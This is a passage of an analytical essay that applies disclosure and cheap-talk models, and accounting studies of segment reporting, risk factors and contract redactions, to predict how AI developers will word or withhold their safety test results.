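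A developer with a good reputation won't necessarily publish more, however. Smith shows that when values follow a normal distribution, the probability of disclosure in this model doesn't depend on the average value. A company known to be excellent tends to have better results, but it also has to beat higher expectations before it benefits from disclosure, and the two effects cancel out.

### Totals without parts

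A company with several segments has more choices than one with a single number to publish or withhold. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* (Arya, Frimor and Mittendorf, 2010) shows that unraveling may then be only partial. In its model, a company competes in several markets and, before it knows its results, would prefer to keep them from its rivals. Unraveling still leads it to disclose the total, but if its segments are similar enough, it doesn't disclose each segment's results.

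Once a company has published a total, it is hard to reveal only one part of it. Suppose a company with two similar segments has published a combined figure of 120. Readers who know nothing else will guess about 60 for each. If the company then announces that one segment is at 80, readers can subtract to find that the other is at 40. The company gains from the good news in one market and loses from the bad news in the other. In the model, it prefers to keep its profits balanced across the segments, so it does not break down the total.

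In *Discretionary Aggregation*, Ebert, Simons and Stecher (2014) reach a similar result in a model without rival firms. A manager receives signals about a project, each good or bad, and only he knows how many there are. If he reports at all, he must give the true net total, but he can choose how far to break it down. He always reports the total, but adds the full detail only if the news is bad enough.

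For example, suppose that every probability of success is equally likely at first, and that the manager then gets two good signals and one bad one. The correct estimate is that the project has a 60% chance of success. If he reports only the net total of +1, a reader who takes this for a single good signal will estimate 67%. With two bad signals and one good one, the correct estimate is 40%, but a reader who takes the net total of −1 for a single bad signal will estimate 33%, so the manager now wants readers to see all three. Investors in the model allow for the possibility that he is hiding pairs of signals that cancel out, which narrows the gap between their estimate and the correct one but doesn't remove it.

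Ebert and colleagues cite Amazon, which reported two segments in 2013, as an example of how little readers may learn about the number of units inside a company. Likewise, readers of AI safety reports rarely know how many tests a developer used to judge a model's overall risk as low. The prediction is that a developer with reassuring results will tend to publish one overall judgement, while a developer with worrying results will provide more detail, including any reassuring results. A long, careful breakdown could therefore signal worse news than a short summary.

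The subtraction argument applies less well to AI because readers have no total to subtract from. Developers can therefore publish an overall judgement and a few favourable parts, which is harder for a company that reconciles its segments to a total.

Atanasov (2024) finds in *Strategic Disclosure Incentives in a Multisegment Firm* that companies have more reason to be transparent when they have several segments rather than one, and when those segments are more varied. Tests for biological and cyber risks differ a great deal, so developers may be less likely to combine those results into one figure than results from several tests of the same danger or from successive versions of one model.

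### Investors, rivals and regulators

A constant disclosure cost simplifies the arithmetic, but it assumes that rivals do the same damage whatever they learn. In practice, a company that reveals a very profitable market will probably attract more competition than one that reveals a poor market. Smith describes two 1990 models that address this problem, one by Darrough and Stoughton and the other by Wagenhofer.

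In Darrough and Stoughton's model, a company that already serves a market faces one rival that might enter. In an example with invented numbers, the company is worth 100 if the market is strong and 40 if it is weak, and entry would halve either figure. The rival enters if it thinks the market is more likely strong than weak.

Suppose first that everyone puts the chance of a strong market at 30%. If companies stay silent, the rival stays out and investors pay 58, the probability-weighted average of 100 and 40. A company with a strong market would please investors by saying so, but it would also bring in the rival and end up worth 50, so it has no reason to speak. A company with a weak market has no reason to speak either, because it would then be worth only 40.

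Now suppose the chance of a strong market is 70%. The rival will enter even if the company discloses nothing, so silence no longer protects the company, and investors will pay only 41 for a silent one. A company with a strong market is worth 50 if it discloses, so it does, and investors can infer that the companies still silent have weak markets.

Wagenhofer's model covers any outside party that can harm the company and is more likely to do so after good news. In some equilibria, the company discloses only moderate results, because poor results would disappoint investors and excellent ones would provoke the outside party.

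For an AI developer, that party could be a regulator. Evidence that a model is very good at finding security flaws may impress customers and investors but may also lead a regulator to demand stronger safeguards or a delay. We expect developers to stress such abilities in material for customers and play them down in documents for regulators, for instance by emphasizing the tasks that the model failed. Wagenhofer's result suggests that they will be most comfortable publishing results that are good enough to sell the model but not to cause alarm. If a regulator already assumes that the model is dangerous and will act regardless, silence protects the developer no better than it protected the company in the 70% case, so the developer may as well publish.

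Regulators and customers can both read a developer's advertisements and system cards, so a developer that plainly contradicts itself in public risks embarrassment. Differences in emphasis are therefore more likely than contradictions, though private reports to a regulator leave more room for contradictions. Verrecchia's survey also mentions models in which having two audiences makes a company more believable, even when nothing stops it from lying. Exaggerating a model's abilities to impress customers may bring on regulation, which gives customers some reason to trust a developer's claims about those abilities.

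Smith distinguishes good news for one company alone, such as lower costs or a technical advance, from good news for the whole market, such as strong demand. A company gains by announcing a technical advance because a rival that learns of it may produce less, whereas a rival that learns demand is strong will produce more. AI developers should therefore be glad to announce that a model beats its competitors, more guarded about which uses earn the most money, and most guarded about methods that a competitor could copy.

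These conclusions are not very robust. Smith describes eight settings that Darrough analysed in 1993, in which small differences in the assumptions change what companies prefer to disclose. If companies compete by choosing how much to produce, each prefers to commit to revealing its costs and hiding what it knows about demand. If they compete on price, each prefers the opposite. Economists also disagree about whether more competition brings more disclosure. According to Verrecchia, it tends to in models of companies threatened by entry, but not in models of companies already competing.

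### Readers who are too generous

In all these models, readers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this with a laboratory game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information and a receiver then chooses an action. The researchers also asked both players about their beliefs, so they could distinguish deliberate silence from confusion.

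Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the full unraveling that theory predicts did not happen. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate.

In one version, the information is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the sender wants the receiver to guess high. A fully sceptical receiver guesses 1 whenever the sender is silent, so a sender with a 2 prefers to show it. If the receiver guesses 2.5 when the sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. If 1s and 2s are equally common, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so the receiver's guess is one point too high on average.

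Investors who overrate silent companies have the same effect as the disclosure cost in the earlier example. If they overrate these companies by 10 points, a company at the threshold gets *T* for publishing and *T*/2 + 10 for staying silent, so *T* is 20. Adding a disclosure cost of 10 raises the threshold to 40, so 40% of companies stay silent, compared with 20% with either problem alone.

Professional investors and regulators may be much more suspicious of silence than people playing an unfamiliar game. But the importance of feedback is a bad sign for AI. An investor who mistakenly trusts a silent company will often discover the mistake within a few quarters, while a reader who mistakenly trusts a silent AI developer may learn nothing for years, because catastrophes are rare and a model can be dangerous without having caused one.

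### Where AI developers do not fit

In one respect, these disclosure models understate how much AI developers will hide. Investors can punish silence by paying less for the company, but the people at risk from an AI model can't. Suppose a developer cares only half as much about readers' opinion as a company cares about its share price. If disclosure still costs 10, the threshold *T* is now where *T*/2 − 10 = *T*/4, so it rises from 20 to 40. If the developer cares only one fifth as much, it publishes nothing.

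These disclosure models also assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Smith suggests that auditors or the threat of lawsuits might ensure this, but no auditor routinely checks an AI developer's test results. A developer can get a more reassuring score on a dangerous-capability test by giving the AI model less time or fewer tools. Readers who know this will discount reassuring results, which gives honest developers less reason to publish them. Developers can also publish statements that are true but too vague to be useful, which the disclosure models mostly leave out.

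The motives assumed in simple models of disclosure may be too cynical. Companies often publish bad news voluntarily, and Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often this happens. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if bad news comes out later. AI developers have similar reasons to disclose, and some of their staff care about safety for its own sake. A developer may also want to persuade governments that the technology is dangerous enough to need rules. If developers regularly publish embarrassing results that nobody else was about to reveal, the simple models leave out something important.

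Verrecchia himself calls the literature a mixture of highly stylised models with no central theory, and says their results are very sensitive to the assumptions. So the thresholds of 20, 41 and 24 shouldn't be taken as forecasts of how many developers will stay silent. The direction of each effect is more useful, particularly where several models agree.

These calculations would still matter under a legal duty to report. In *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, Dye (2013) assumes that companies under such a duty weigh the costs and benefits before complying, since they pay a penalty only if they are caught. If the expected penalty for silence is 5 in the example with a disclosure cost of 10 (for instance, a fine of 50 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught), staying silent is worth *T*/2 − 5, and the threshold falls from 20 to 10. Half of the companies that used to stay silent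 now publish, while the worst 10% of all companies remain silent.

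## Why do companies report vaguely?

A duty to report makes silence riskier, but a company can often meet that duty with a true statement that conveys very little. The invented company that lost $80 million on Models could write that the unit "continued to invest ahead of revenue". This is strategic vagueness if the company chose the imprecise statement because a precise one would have led readers to act against its interest, for instance by demanding cuts.

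Economists use different models to explain vague statements, depending on whether anyone can check them. "We judge the overall risk to be low" is very hard to check. "The AI model completed fewer than half of the tasks" is also vague, but the test records could prove it false.

### When nobody can check the statement

Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) give earnings forecasts as a case where a company may face little penalty for lying, because a "safe harbor" rule protects it from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Economists call communication "cheap talk" when lying carries no penalty at all. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982).

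Suppose the safety of an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and every value is equally likely. Only the developer knows the number. The reader wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, while the developer wants the estimate to be too high by *b*, called the bias. If the true value is *s* and the reader's estimate is *a*, the reader loses (*s* − *a*)² and the developer loses (*s* + *b* − *a*)².

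A developer with a bias of 0.05 and a model at 0.50 wants readers to believe 0.55. It doesn't want them to believe 0.90, perhaps because customers who trusted the model that much would drop their precautions and the developer would share the blame for an accident. We expect the bias to be larger when more revenue depends on a reassuring report, and smaller when the developer would bear more of the harm.

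Exact numbers can't work here. If readers believed them, the developer at 0.50 would report 0.55, and so would others in its position. Readers would learn to subtract 0.05, developers would add more, and the numbers would become uninformative. Broad bands can work because claiming the next band up may require a developer to exaggerate by more than it wants to.

The bands have to leave a developer exactly on a boundary indifferent between them. Suppose one band runs from *x*₀ to *x*₁ and the next from *x*₁ to *x*₂. The reader estimates the midpoint of whichever band the developer reports, and the developer at *x*₁ wants an estimate of *x*₁ + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows, this gives

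*x*₂ = 2*x*₁ − *x*₀ + 4*b*,

so each band is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.05, the bands grow by 0.2 each time. Three bands fill the scale if the first is 0.13 wide. A fourth won't fit, because the increases alone would add up to 1.2.

| Bias | Bands in the most informative equilibrium | Reader's estimates | Reduction in the reader's average squared error, compared with no report |
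|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.20 | 0–0.10, 0.10–1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0.50 | 0% |

The most reassuring risk band is always the widest. With a bias of 0.05, a report of "low risk" covers the safest 53% of models, while "high risk" covers only the most dangerous 13%. Readers can take a report of high risk fairly literally, since no developer wants to look more dangerous than it is. With a bias of 0.20, a developer can credibly report only whether its model is among the most dangerous 10%.

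Readers in this model know what each band means, and their estimates are right on average. Wolitzky points out that with these preferences both sides do better when the reports are more informative, so the developer loses from the vagueness too. Even a developer that cared only about its own interests might therefore welcome an outside tester whom readers trust. The table shows a best case, because there is always another equilibrium in which readers ignore everything the developer says.

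Official risk levels help only in part. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible values, 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and a speaker with a bias of 0.1875, meaning it wants the listener's estimate to be that much higher than the true value. When the true value is 0, the speaker would rather claim 0.25, which is only 0.0625 away from the estimate it wants. With a bias below 0.125, it would tell the truth, because the true value would be closer to the estimate it wants than the next level up. But this result depends on there being no values between the levels. If risk varies continuously, a developer just on the wrong side of a threshold can still gain by claiming the better level.

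If a developer wants to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth, its claims about how safe a model is convey no information. Its comparisons between risks may still be believable. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, and an honest answer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might be credible when it says that cyberattacks worry it more than biological weapons. This would not hold if the developer expected alarm about one risk to hurt it more than alarm about the other, and Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust to small changes in the speaker's preferences.

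### When the statement has to be true

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) studies messages that may be imprecise but must include the truth. In its examples, a college ranked tenth will probably call itself a "top 10" college, and wine from an unremarkable part of Bordeaux is labelled simply "Bordeaux".

Suppose an AI model completes 45 out of 100 dangerous tasks, and its developer reports that it completed "fewer than half". A fully sceptical reader assumes the worst number consistent with that wording, which is 49, so the developer would have done better to publish 45. If every reader reasons this way, developers gain nothing from vagueness and publish exact figures, for the same reason that they would disclose a result rather than stay silent. A naive reader instead assumes the middle of the range, about 25, so the vague wording makes the model look much safer than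 the exact figure would.

In cheap talk, where nobody can check a statement, reassuring statements are the vaguest, and readers need to know how biased the company is to interpret them. Under verifiable vagueness, where statements must be true, companies give exact figures for good results and, for bad results, ranges that extend towards the good end. Readers then only have to assume the worst result the range allows.

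### Do readers see through it?

People seem to prefer being vague to lying when they can do either. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010), 96 participants played a game in pairs, 32 in each of three versions. A leader learned whether a joint project had a low, middle or high value and decided whether to contribute. A follower saw the leader's decision, and in two versions a message, before deciding whether to contribute too. When the project had the middle value, the pair earned most if both contributed, but the follower earned more by letting the leader contribute alone, so the leader had a reason to hide the value.

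When leaders had to name a single value, they lied in more than 70% of the middle cases. In 43.3% of these cases, they contributed and claimed the value was high. In the version that let them name several values or leave the message blank, this figure fell to 18.3%, and many leaders used the vague options instead.

Vagueness should work only if leaders are also vague when they have good news, and they mostly weren't. In 75.9% of the high cases, they contributed and plainly announced a high value. A message of "middle or high" was therefore a bad sign, but followers did not treat it as one. When the leader had contributed, they followed after 70.8% of these messages, which was not significantly different from 86.9% after "high". With only four independent groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The deception was also fairly harmless, since it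 helped the pair earn more in total, and people may be less willing to mislead readers they could hurt.

Deversi and colleagues tested a sharper conflict of interest with 158 participants over 15 rounds. A sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. Under the precise rule, senders could reveal the exact number or stay silent. Under the flexible rule, they could also give any range that included it. A sender with a 2 could say "2 to 5", which a sceptical receiver would read as 2 and a naive one as the midpoint, 3.5.

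Senders used the flexible rule much as the theory predicts. The most common message was a range from the true number up to 5, except that senders with a 1 more often stayed silent. Overall, senders disclosed something 75% of the time under the flexible rule and 51.5% under the precise one. The researchers classified 43% of receivers as naive, and these receivers' guesses were about 0.25 points closer to the truth under the precise rule. Sceptical receivers did slightly worse under the precise rule, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

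Across all receivers, the benefit of precision was small and not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers left out senders who had played poorly, a test they devised after seeing the data. They argue that companies are more like the senders who played well. This is plausible, but the overall result is still weaker than the result for naive receivers. Receivers learned the true number after every round and became more sceptical with practice.

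A company can also report the exact truth in a form that is hard to use. Jin, Luca and Martin, who ran the silence experiment described earlier, studied this in *Complex Disclosure* (2018). Senders had to report a whole number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could split it into as many as 20 numbers that added up to it. A sender with a 7 could show "7", or show 9, −4, 6, −8 and 4 and give the receiver 60 seconds to add them up. The 294 participants played 30 rounds, in both roles.

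When they had one of the two worst numbers, senders chose reports of at least 15 numbers more than 72% of the time. When they had one of the two best, they chose reports of five or fewer numbers equally often. This helped the senders, because receivers guessed 1.2 points too high on average when the true number was 1. Bad arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because a sceptical receiver could have inferred from the length alone that the number was probably low. When asked, about 13% of participants overestimated the numbers behind the longest reports, and 34% overrated their own performance on an arithmetic test. Both groups guessed too high by a wider margin than other receivers. Feedback after every round reduced these mistakes but did not remove them.

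Overconfidence could matter for AI because the people who read a 200-page system card closely may be the most confident that they have understood it. But outside the laboratory, length is weak evidence of bad faith because some subjects are complicated. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that companies use complex language sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform, and find that complexity doesn't simply rise as performance gets worse.

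### Risk factors in annual reports

Since December 2005, the SEC has required most public companies to describe their most significant risk factors in their annual report, the 10-K. The rule sets the topic but leaves most of the wording to the company, which makes it a close precedent for reports on AI risk.

The average 10-K grew from roughly 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, according to figures that Jin and colleagues cite, and General Electric's for 2014 ran to 257 pages. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate. New regulatory requirements explained most of the growth, and nearly all of the growth was in three topics, one of which was risk factors. The SEC had discouraged generic risk factors from the start, but this was evidently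 not enough. In 2020 it told companies to put risks that could apply to any business under a separate heading at the end of the risk factor section, and to add a summary if the section exceeded 15 pages.

Still, a reader can learn something from how much a company writes about a danger, even if each sentence is bland. Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014) found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* that companies facing greater risk wrote more about it, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced.

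Investors seem to learn more from specific risk disclosures than from vague ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured how often companies named particular people, places, organisations, amounts and dates in the risk-factor sections of their annual reports. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risk. The companies chose how specific to be, so those with more specific risk factors may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Still, the findings suggest that investors do not ignore this part of the report.

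Segment reports can also be complete without being informative. *The Interplay between Segment Disclosure Quantity and Quality* (André, Filip and Moldovan, 2014) examined 270 European companies when IFRS 8 took effect in 2009. It counted the line items each company reported per segment, such as assets or depreciation, and measured how much profitability varied between the company's segments. Low variation suggests that a company has combined more and less profitable businesses in the same segment, though it can also mean that its businesses are similarly profitable.

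Some companies with reason to fear competitors gave fewer line items than the standard suggests. Among those that gave about the suggested number, companies that faced more competition or innovated more tended to report segments with more similar profits. They apparently provided the suggested number of items but obscured how profits differed across the business. Financial analysts didn't always notice. Within this group, their forecasts were no more accurate for companies with high-quality segments than for those with average ones.

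### Honest reasons to be vague

A vague statement may be the most accurate one available. If a developer's experts put the chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon at anything from 1% to 20%, reporting "4%" would imply more certainty than they have. Deversi and colleagues accept that a rule demanding precision would leave readers too certain in such cases. An honest developer can still publish the range and explain what would narrow it, which is far more informative than calling the risk "low".

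Companies also report vaguely because they fear liability. A developer that promises its safeguards will block 99% of dangerous requests gives a court a specific claim to check against what happened. Promising "robust safeguards" is safer, even for a developer that believes the 99% figure. But vagueness doesn't always protect the company. In Drugov and Troya Martinez's model in *Vague Lies*, a seller that gives less precise advice is harder to convict of misleading buyers, but can expect a larger fine if found guilty.

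Security can also justify leaving out how an attacker could get past a safeguard. It is a much weaker reason to leave out the safeguard's failure rate. Attackers learn little from that rate, though they could use a very high one to choose which model to try first.

Vagueness for these reasons should look different from strategic vagueness. Companies that are uncertain about their results will be vague about good and bad ones alike. Companies that fear liability will be vague mostly about promises and reassuring forecasts, because those can prove too optimistic. Companies worried about security will be vague about methods more than scores. None of these reasons explains well why a developer would give precise figures for strong test results but only adjectives for weak results on similar tests.

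### What to expect from AI developers

If a law specifies which topics a risk report must cover but not how precisely, we expect reports to cover every required topic in vague terms. Developers that would otherwise have left out a subject will write a few safe sentences about it, and a regulator who counts the topics covered will be misled. In the experiment by Deversi and colleagues, the same count would have favoured the flexible rule, under which senders disclosed more often but naive receivers made larger mistakes.

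Developers' reports are likely to be vaguest where their interests conflict most with the reader's. This is probably the case when they report on a model about to go on sale, or on a result close to a threshold that would force them to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. They have less reason to be vague about a model they have withdrawn. Legal liability could either reduce or increase vagueness, because it gives developers a larger stake in preventing harm but also makes precise promises riskier.

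If developers are strategically vague, we would also expect their overall judgements to look different from their test results. Outsiders can't check overall judgements, so developers should use "low risk" for a wide variety of models and admit high risk more rarely and in more specific terms. Someone with access to the records could check test results, so developers should give figures for good results and use phrases such as "some residual weaknesses" for bad ones. If they report weak scores as exactly as strong ones when no rule requires it, strategic vagueness is a poor explanation of how they write.

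## Do companies hide segments to protect secrets or to hide failure?

Companies that resist reporting a segment usually say that rivals would exploit the figures. A manager who wants to hide a failing unit can say the same, so the stated reason is weak evidence of the real one. Accounting researchers have therefore studied which units companies hide and what happens to the companies once they have to reveal them.

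### What each motive predicts

A company worried about proprietary cost should hide its most profitable units, while one whose managers want to avoid scrutiny should hide its worst ones. The invented company with garden tools, bicycles and dental equipment could combine two of its three units in any of these ways:

| Combined segment: revenue / profit ($m) | Unit reported separately: profit or loss ($m) | Unit that readers can't see | Likelier motive |
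|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tools and dental equipment: 700 / 130 | Bicycles: −30 | The very profitable one | Protection from rivals |
| Garden tools and bicycles: 800 / 10 | Dental equipment: 90 | The failing one | Avoiding scrutiny |
| Bicycles and dental equipment: 500 / 60 | Garden tools: 40 | Both | Either |

A 10% margin may be poor in one industry and excellent in another, so researchers often compare a unit's profitability with what is normal for its industry. They call the difference abnormal profit. If hidden units tend to have high abnormal profits, companies are probably protecting them from rivals, but if those profits tend to be low, managers are probably avoiding questions about poor performance.

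Outsiders usually can't run this test, because they don't know how profitable the hidden units are. SFAS 131 made it possible by requiring companies that adopted the standard to restate the previous year's segments under the new rules. Researchers then had two reports on the same company for the same year, and any unit that appeared only in the restated one was a unit the company had previously combined with something else.

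A newly revealed unit does not prove that a company meant to conceal it, because the two standards define segments differently and an honest company could have reported different segments under each. But honest differences should not consistently hide either the best units or the worst. The method also misses any unit that a company hid under both standards.

### Opposite findings from the same rule change

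The first evidence came from before the new standard. *The association between competition and managers' business segment reporting decisions* (Harris, 1998) found that companies were less likely to report an activity as a separate segment if it was in a less competitive industry. This fits the proprietary motive, since a company with few competitors can earn unusually high profits for years and has more to lose if its figures attract new competitors. But Harris had to infer the motive from the type of industry, because companies did not publish the profits of units they had not reported separately.

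Botosan and Stanford (2005), in *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, could see those profits in the restated reports. Christine Botosan, who later voted against the FASB's 2023 amendment, and Stanford chose companies that had claimed to have only one segment under SFAS 14 and then reported several under SFAS 131, reasoning that these companies probably had the strongest motives to withhold. The companies had hidden profitable segments in industries that were less competitive than their main business. Botosan and Stanford found no evidence that they had used the old rules to mask poor performance. Hiding these segments made the companies look as if they were doing worse than their competitors when they weren't, which managers would be unlikely to choose if they mainly wanted to impress shareholders.

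Berger and Hann (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also compared the original and restated segments, but included companies that had originally reported more than one. According to *Managers' Segment Financial Reporting Choice* (Alfonso, Hollie and Yu, 2012), Berger and Hann found that companies with high agency costs had been withholding segments with low abnormal profits. They found only mixed evidence that companies withheld segments to protect proprietary information.

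Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is an extreme case of the agency motive. Alfonso and colleagues cite the SEC's case against Richard Causey, an Enron executive. According to the SEC, Enron "reorganized" its segments at the end of the first quarter of 2001 and moved much of its heavily promoted retail energy business into its wholesale business, concealing hundreds of millions of dollars in retail losses that it would otherwise have had to disclose. On paper, the move looks much like combining Models with Cloud.

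Alfonso and colleagues also found that companies with higher agency costs were less likely to show a difference between the combined profit of their segments and their consolidated profit. They interpret this as a sign that these companies disclose less. This interpretation is debatable, because a company that charges all its head-office costs to its segments would also show no difference. The researchers describe their work as somewhat exploratory.

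### Evidence from inside the companies

In *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) used confidential US Census Bureau data on individual plants to find hidden units without waiting for a new rule to reveal them. They grouped each company's plants by four-digit industry code, called each group a "pseudo-segment", and checked whether the company reported it as a separate segment or combined it with other business. Bicycles and dental equipment have different four-digit codes, so the researchers would have noticed that the invented company had merged them into "health and leisure".

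Companies were more likely to combine a pseudo-segment with other business when reporting it separately had higher proprietary or agency costs, and when their circumstances gave them more discretion under the rules. The researchers could not observe either kind of cost directly, so they estimated both from characteristics of the company and the pseudo-segment. Industry codes also don't necessarily match how management runs a company, so a company that combined two codes may have had one manager in charge of both.

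Bens and colleagues found both motives at work among companies that report several segments, but no evidence of the agency motive among companies that report only one. Botosan and Stanford also found no agency motive, and they had studied only companies that used to report a single segment. Much of the conflict with Berger and Hann may therefore come from the choice of companies. The reason single-segment companies differ is less clear. Managers may more often prop up a weak business in large, diversified groups, which are also more likely to report several segments.

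### The trouble with measuring competition

Researchers who study the proprietary motive need to measure how much a company has to fear from rivals. Many use industry concentration, such as the four largest companies' share of sales, and assume that a concentrated industry has little competition. In a draft paper, *The Geography of Disclosure*, Leung and Verriest (2014) object that two companies that share a whole market may still compete fiercely on price. They also cite Dedman and Lennox, who found that the usual measures have little or no relation to how much competition managers think they face.

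The data are often poor as well. The US Census covers private companies but comes out infrequently, while figures on listed companies are available every quarter, so many researchers use only those figures. Suppose two listed companies each have 10% of the market for dental equipment, and 40 private companies have 2% each. The four largest companies have 24% of the market, but a researcher with data only on listed companies would conclude that two companies have all of it.

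Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2009), in *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data*, compared measures based on Compustat, the standard database of listed companies, with Census measures. The correlation was only 0.13, so the Compustat measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the Census measure. The Federal Reserve (2023) has also warned against using Compustat to measure industry concentration. ITIF, an American think tank, reports the Federal Reserve's correlations for 2002 to 2017 in *Unmasking Methodological Flaws in the Research Linking Concentration and Inflation* (2024). They were between 0.1 and 0.2 for the share of the top four companies, and some were slightly negative for another common measure of concentration. According to Leung and Verriest, earlier results can reverse when researchers include private companies.

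Researchers disagree about what the proprietary motive predicts, so better data would not settle the question. Harris, and Botosan and Stanford, saw the motive in companies that hid units in industries with little competition, where there were high profits to protect. Others, including André and colleagues in the study of 270 European companies described in the previous section, see it in companies that hide more when they face a lot of competition, because more rivals could use what they learn. If both patterns count as evidence for the motive, it is hard to see what result would count against it. Leung and Verriest suggest that the source of the competition matters, and cite a 2010 study by Li in which companies disclosed more when they faced possible new entrants and less when they faced existing rivals.

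Leung and Verriest tried to avoid measures of competition by using World Bank data on the time and cost of starting a business in each country. They studied the regions that large European companies reported when IFRS 8 took effect in 2009. A company should have less to fear from disclosing its results in a country where rivals would find it hard to set up. Companies were more likely to have already disclosed regions where starting a business was harder under the old rules, and the regions they had hidden tended to be richer. The study also found signs of the agency motive, since companies that many analysts followed, or that had poor growth prospects, were more likely to disclose their operations in fast-growing economies.

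### Was competitive harm just an excuse?

*Proprietary Costs and Corporate Lobbying Against Changes in Mandatory Disclosure* (Zhou, 2022) tests the proprietary motive in another way, by examining whether companies suffered when they lost their secrecy. It studies companies that had lobbied against SFAS 131 on the grounds that it would harm them competitively.

There was good reason to be suspicious of these companies. In the research summary *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?*, Zhou cites a 1996 study in which Dechow and colleagues examined companies that opposed a rule on stock options. The companies said that treating options as an expense would hurt their performance, but the researchers concluded that top executives really wanted to avoid scrutiny of their pay.

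The FASB weakened its proposal before issuing SFAS 131, so some of the companies that had complained could keep their existing segments, but others still had to change theirs. Zhou compared the two groups before and after the new standard, using the companies that kept their segments to estimate what would have happened to the others without the new disclosures. This assumes that profitability would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. To use invented figures, if profitability fell from 12% to 10% in companies that had to change their segments and from 12% to 11.5% in those that didn't, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

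Companies that had to change their segments did worse than the others after SFAS 131 took effect, though not before. The effect was larger for companies that had to add more segments. Their sales growth and profit margins fell, but they used their assets as efficiently as before. Companies that had earned unusually high margins seem to have accepted lower ones to protect their market share, while the others lost more market share. We would expect this pattern if rivals had learned where to attack these companies.

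The companies that complained also don't seem to have been hiding failures. They were profitable and growing, faced more competition, and were more likely to spend on research and development and less likely to allocate funds inefficiently among their units. Zhou found similar harm in companies that had not lobbied but whose industry associations had. In industries whose associations had stayed out of the debate, companies that had to change their segments did no worse than others.

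The comparison is imperfect because companies that had to change their segments had been combining more to begin with and may have differed in other ways. These differences are less likely to explain the result, since the groups diverged only after the rule changed.

An earlier version of the study, presented in 2018 as *Proprietary Costs, Agency Costs, and the Heterogeneity in the Economic Consequences*, also looked at companies that had opposed the standard without citing competitive harm. Their operating performance and internal allocation of funds improved after SFAS 131. This suggests that they had been hiding inefficiency and disclosure made them deal with it. The published abstract does not mention this result, so it deserves less weight than the others.

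If it is right, companies in the 1990s were fairly honest about their reasons for hiding segments, but companies under other rules may not be. The FASB had refused to exempt companies that claimed competitive harm, so a company gained little by making the claim falsely. If a regulator does grant such exemptions, companies with failures to hide have a strong incentive to claim competitive harm too.

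*Breaking it Down* (Berger, Choi and Tomar, 2019) studied a rule change in the other direction, when South Korea let companies stop publishing a breakdown of their cost of sales. Profitability rose by 1.6 percentage points in companies that began to withhold it, apparently because rivals could no longer learn from their improvements in production. That figure probably overstates the benefit for an average company, because companies chose whether to withhold the breakdown and those with the most to gain presumably did. The researchers also surveyed managers at 1,257 US public companies, who indicated that they would invest less in cutting production costs if they had to publish such a breakdown.

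### What companies black out of their contracts

US companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, but they can redact information that is proprietary and not material to investors. Until 2019, they had to ask the SEC for permission first. Redactions are useful for studying why companies withhold information because readers can usually see that something is missing.

*Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, as the proprietary motive suggests. Companies making losses were also more likely to redact, which fits either motive. A struggling company may be unusually vulnerable to rivals, or it may have agreed to terms that its managers would rather not explain. Companies redacted less when they were issuing long-term debt, presumably because lenders charge more when they have less information. When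 companies redacted, their shares became harder to trade, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened because traders were more worried that the other side knew something they didn't.

Bao, Kim and Su (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in a study summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. As a sign that managers had bad news, they used how heavily investors were betting on a fall in the share price, beyond what other factors could explain. When these bets were high, companies requested redactions more often in the following quarter. Companies that redacted at such times tended to perform badly afterwards, while those that redacted when the bets were low tended to do well. Some redactions therefore seem to hide bad news and others to protect real advantages. The link between bad news and redaction was stronger in companies with less risk of being sued and less monitoring by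 large investors.

The researchers mention Tesla, which made almost 3,000 redactions during two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. This example alone proves little, because Tesla was starting to mass-produce a new car at the time and probably had supply terms worth hiding from competitors.

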